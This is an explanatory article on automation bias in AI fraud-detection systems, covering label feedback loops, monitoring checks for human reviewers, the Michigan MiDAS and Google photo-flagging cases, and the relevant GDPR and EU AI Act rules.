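The error gets into the model if the insurer retrains it on these records. Suppose 72 of the 180 fraudulent claims and 49 of the 490 honest ones have an invoice file created after the claim. The true fraud rate among those 121 claims is 60%. Handlers find late dates persuasive, so they uphold 68 of the 72 and 40 of the 49. The records now label 108 of the 121 claims as fraud, or 89%.

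A model retrained on those labels will give late dates too much weight. Next month it will give a higher score to an honest customer whose plumber sent a second copy, and handlers who see that score will be more inclined to uphold the flag. The report's standing message will change from "about 27 of every 100 flagged claims prove fraudulent" to "about 46". The 18 frauds that handlers cleared and the 20 that the model missed will also be used in training as examples of honest claims.

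Some suppliers recommend this kind of loop. American Banker's *Lightning Talk* (2025), a presentation about software for assessing small businesses, recommends that the AI learn from analysts' corrections and says trust grows as correction rates fall. But correction rates also fall when analysts stop checking. Accounting Today's *Humans* warns that a model which learns from its users can become less useful if firms don't control it properly.

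The simplest protection is to record the basis for each label. "The plumber had no record of the job and the customer admitted it" is a much better label than "handler upheld the flag". The insurer can train on labels like the first and leave out those like the second, or give them less weight. But well-documented cases are not typical, so the insurer should still test the retrained model on a random sample of cases that someone has investigated properly.

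### Five checks

Ugale (2026), who heads the Program Integrity Alliance, a US non-profit that works on public spending, argues that anti-fraud agencies should audit how people use AI output as well as whether the model is accurate. His article, also called *Bias in the Loop*, treats over-reliance on risk scores as a predictable result of working under pressure. For the insurer, a monthly programme of checks could look like this:

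| Check | What it can detect | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|
| Blind second review of 100 flagged claims, mixed with 25 ordinary ones | Whether the flag makes handlers more suspicious | 5,000 |
| Audit of 100 unflagged claims | Fraud that the model misses | 4,000 |
| 20 planted wrong flags | How often handlers uphold a flag that is known to be wrong | 800 |
| Review times | Decisions too quick for anyone to have read the file | Almost nothing |
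| Outcomes of appeals | Wrong accusations against people who contest them | Little extra |

The checks cost 9,800 in total, on top of the 26,800 the insurer already spends on reviewing flags. If a wrongful refusal does harm worth 2,000, the checks are worth their cost once they lead to changes that prevent five such refusals a month.

In a **blind second review**, a second handler judges the claim without seeing the flag or the first decision. If the second handlers uphold 36% of flagged claims and the first ones upheld 46%, the flag probably caused the difference. A 10-point gap in one month's sample of 100 could be due to chance, so the insurer would need about three months of results.

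Agreement between the two handlers doesn't prove they are right. If both believe that an honest plumber's invoice never has a late file date, they will make the same mistake independently. The insurer can send some of the sample, including cases where the handlers agree, for a full investigation, but that costs 300 a claim instead of 40.

**Audits of unflagged claims** are the only check that can uncover a kind of fraud the model never flags. They are slow because only about one unflagged claim in 470 is fraudulent. A year of audits would cover 1,200 claims, cost 48,000, and include two or three frauds.

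False findings are a bigger danger. If the auditors wrongly suspected 5% of honest customers, they would report about 60 of them along with the two or three real frauds. The insurer might then conclude that the model was missing more than twenty times as much fraud as it really was. Someone therefore has to investigate each suspicion before it is counted as fraud. Auditing only claims just below the threshold would find more fraud per claim audited, but would miss the frauds that the model scores as perfectly safe.

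**Planted cases.** In June 2026, American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reported on reviewers who stop noticing errors because the AI is nearly always right. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told the magazine that people are bad at finding a one-in-a-million error and that their attention drifts if nothing is ever wrong. The consultant Leigh Coney suggests occasionally inserting errors into the AI's output, recording who catches them and sharing the results anonymously with the team. He also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after checking, since high confidence with low accuracy signals trouble.

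Most of the insurer's flags are wrong, so its handlers see plenty of errors. Hall's warning applies better to the 70 claims in the top group, of which only 10 are honest. Planted cases would be most useful there. Coney's methods seem sensible, but the article doesn't report any test of them on bank staff.

The insurer could plant old claims that solid evidence later cleared, with the names changed. If handlers uphold 30% of wrong flags, they will uphold about 6 of the 20 cases planted each month, but the number could easily be 2 or 10 by chance. Six months of results would narrow the estimate to within about 8 percentage points. Handlers can't contact the invented people in these claims, so planted cases test how they read a file and not how they investigate. Handlers may also learn to recognise planted cases. The insurer must keep these cases out of its training data and fraud statistics.

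The software already records **review times**. A handler who upholds a flag on a forty-page file in thirty seconds hasn't read it. Barot (2024), in *Believing or doubting*, an article for the research lab of France's data protection authority, cites research in which people with very little time followed the system closely. Review times can also reveal a staff shortage. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* points out that AI can increase the number of decisions much faster than a company can hire people to check them. If the insurer's flags doubled and its staff stayed the same, the 15 minutes per claim would fall to seven and a half.

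Review times are better for choosing which decisions to check again than for judging handlers' work. A quick decision may be right if the claim is simple, and a file can stay open while the handler is at lunch. If managers set a minimum time, handlers will probably wait before clicking.

**Appeals.** An appeal often brings evidence that the handler never had, but appeals check only the decisions that people contest. If 15 of the 147 wrongly accused customers appeal and win, the insurer has reversed 5% of its 309 fraud findings, although 48% of them are wrong. The success rate among appeals can instead overstate the error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Nobody appeals against being cleared, so appeals don't reveal missed fraud.

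### Michigan's unemployment system

From October 2013 to August 2015, the US state of Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims and impose penalties. Some findings came from the computer alone, and the computer passed others to an investigator. The state later reviewed the cases in which people hadn't appealed, with results given in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

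| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The investigators' cases were reversed about half as often, but this doesn't prove that the investigators prevented half the errors, because the computer may have referred a different kind of case to them. Thousands of wrong findings clearly did get past a person.

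Some people still owed money after a reversal. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. In the terms used for the plumber's invoice, the records could support a statement about an overpayment, but the state had accused people of fraud.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the reversals in about half the cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost their job would seem to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including the weeks on benefits. An investigator or second reviewer who accepted the average would find fraud,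 however carefully they read the file. In another 15%, the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new.

Appeals showed that Michigan's unemployment system was wrongly accusing people of fraud, but not how many. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found only 8% of appeals had confirmed the fraud. The auditor also found that the agency hadn't given people proper notice in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time. Appeals settled only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. The later review reversed around 70% of the other 62,784.

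The state stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015. An agency spokesman told Michigan Public (*State review*, 2016) that trained staff now made every fraud decision and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information. This contact matters because a reviewer who has only the computer's figures can do little except agree with them.

### A father's photographs

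The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes a father in San Francisco who photographed his toddler's infection in February 2021 to track it. A nurse then asked the family to send pictures for the doctor. The father's phone copied his photographs to Google, whose software flagged them as child abuse material. Google closed his account and reported him to the authorities. A police investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. The father appealed to Google twice, the second time with the police report, and Google rejected both appeals.

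Human review didn't prevent the mistake. A later New York Times article, quoted in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*, says moderators had judged that the photographs broke Google's rules. The same happened to a father in Houston. The police cleared him after he showed them his messages to the pediatrician, but neither man got his account back.

The photographs alone didn't show why the fathers had taken them. A blind second review of the same images might well have produced the same answer, so reviewers should have asked the parents before deciding. Google said its reviewers hadn't seen a rash or redness in Mark's pictures, and that a later search of his account had found an older video it also considered problematic. Mark thought the video probably showed a private family moment. Searching years of family pictures for more evidence is a poor way to test a suspicion,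 because a large enough collection is likely to contain something a suspicious reviewer could misinterpret.

Google stood by its decisions, so it presumably recorded both cases as correct flags, upheld by human review and on appeal. The cases came to light because the fathers spoke to a reporter, so we can't tell from them how often such mistakes happen.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) made it much harder for a company to argue that a human signature is enough to avoid this rule.

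The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score but not how it weighed the data, and argued that the banks made the decisions. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, and the Court of Justice held that a score that determines the outcome to this extent is itself an automated decision.

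Such decisions are lawful only if a contract makes them necessary, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise. People must also have safeguards, including the right to give their side, to challenge the decision and to have a human step in.

Barot reads the ruling as a finding that the bank employees' involvement wasn't meaningful. The judgment is narrower, because it concerns a score that one company supplies to another, and the Court was partly worried that neither would have to explain it. It doesn't settle how the law applies to an insurer that runs its own model. Still, the insurer would be wise to calculate separately for each score level how often handlers uphold flags. Handlers who uphold 46% of flags overall could be upholding every flag at the highest level, where the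 score would in effect determine the outcome.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation and must have the authority and competence to go against it. Its guidance, *Meaningful human involvement*, gives the example of a manager who rejects a job applicant with one click because of a low automated score, which may not count as meaningful involvement.

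The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Under the current text, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 14*, the provider of a high-risk system must supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it:

- understand its limits and interpret its output correctly
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it
- disregard, override or reverse its output

The article doesn't set a maximum error rate for reviewers. A provider might try to meet the second point with an on-screen warning, but the experiments by Vicente and Matute give little reason to think it would help much.

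These duties don't apply yet. An amending law moved the date for most uses on the Act's high-risk list (Annex III) from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

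Many fraud systems may never fall under these rules. Annex III covers credit scoring but exempts financial fraud detection, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) asks how far that exemption goes. For insurance, Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies. William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*, an analysis of the Commission's draft guidelines, says the insurance category has no fraud exemption but excludes systems used only for managing claims. The invented insurer's model would therefore probably not be high-risk. Annex III does list systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits.

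It is less clear whether content moderation tools count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) say that a tool that scans text and pictures for illegal content doesn't belong in the biometric categorisation category, but it could still fall into another high-risk category. The final guidelines are due by August 2027. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system off the high-risk list. The GDPR can still apply to systems that aren't on the list.

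### What the accused person needs to know

Northern Express reports that a Michigan claimant named Martin spent a year and a half fighting a fraud accusation and learned the details only at the end. Her part-time employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. The employer had reported what she actually earned each week, and the figures didn't match. If the first letter had shown the two sets of figures side by side, she could have explained the difference at once.

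To contest a flag, people need to know which facts look wrong, what the organisation thinks those facts might mean, and what evidence would change its mind. They also need to know what part software played, what will happen if they don't reply, the deadline, and who will hear an appeal. The person hearing the appeal should have authority to reverse the decision and should not be the original reviewer.

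The insurer should ask before it decides, and through a channel that still works. The San Francisco investigator couldn't reach Mark because closing his Google account had also cut off his phone number and email. For the water-damage claim, the letter could read:

> We have not yet decided your claim. The plumber's invoice is dated 27 February, but the file you sent us was created on 6 March, three days after you claimed. There may be a simple reason, such as the plumber sending you a second copy. Please send us the plumber's record of the job or proof that you paid, or phone us to explain, within 30 days. Please tell us if you need longer. If we don't hear from you, we will decide using the documents we have. Software selected your claim for checking, and a claims handler will make the decision. If we refuse the claim, we will give you our reasons, and you can ask a senior colleague who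 has not worked on it to review the decision.

The letter leaves out the score because "The late date added 21 points" would help the customer even less than it helps the handler, and few organisations could explain the score well. In the *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), only 6% of respondents felt completely confident explaining how AI models make anti-fraud decisions. But if the decision counts as automated under the GDPR, the customer can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

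An honest customer can't answer an accusation without knowing the facts behind it, and at this insurer honest customers would receive almost three-quarters of the letters. Such letters can also teach fraudsters what to avoid. A forger who received this one would learn to check the file date next time. That is a good reason to keep the model's weights and thresholds private, but not to leave the facts out of the letters.
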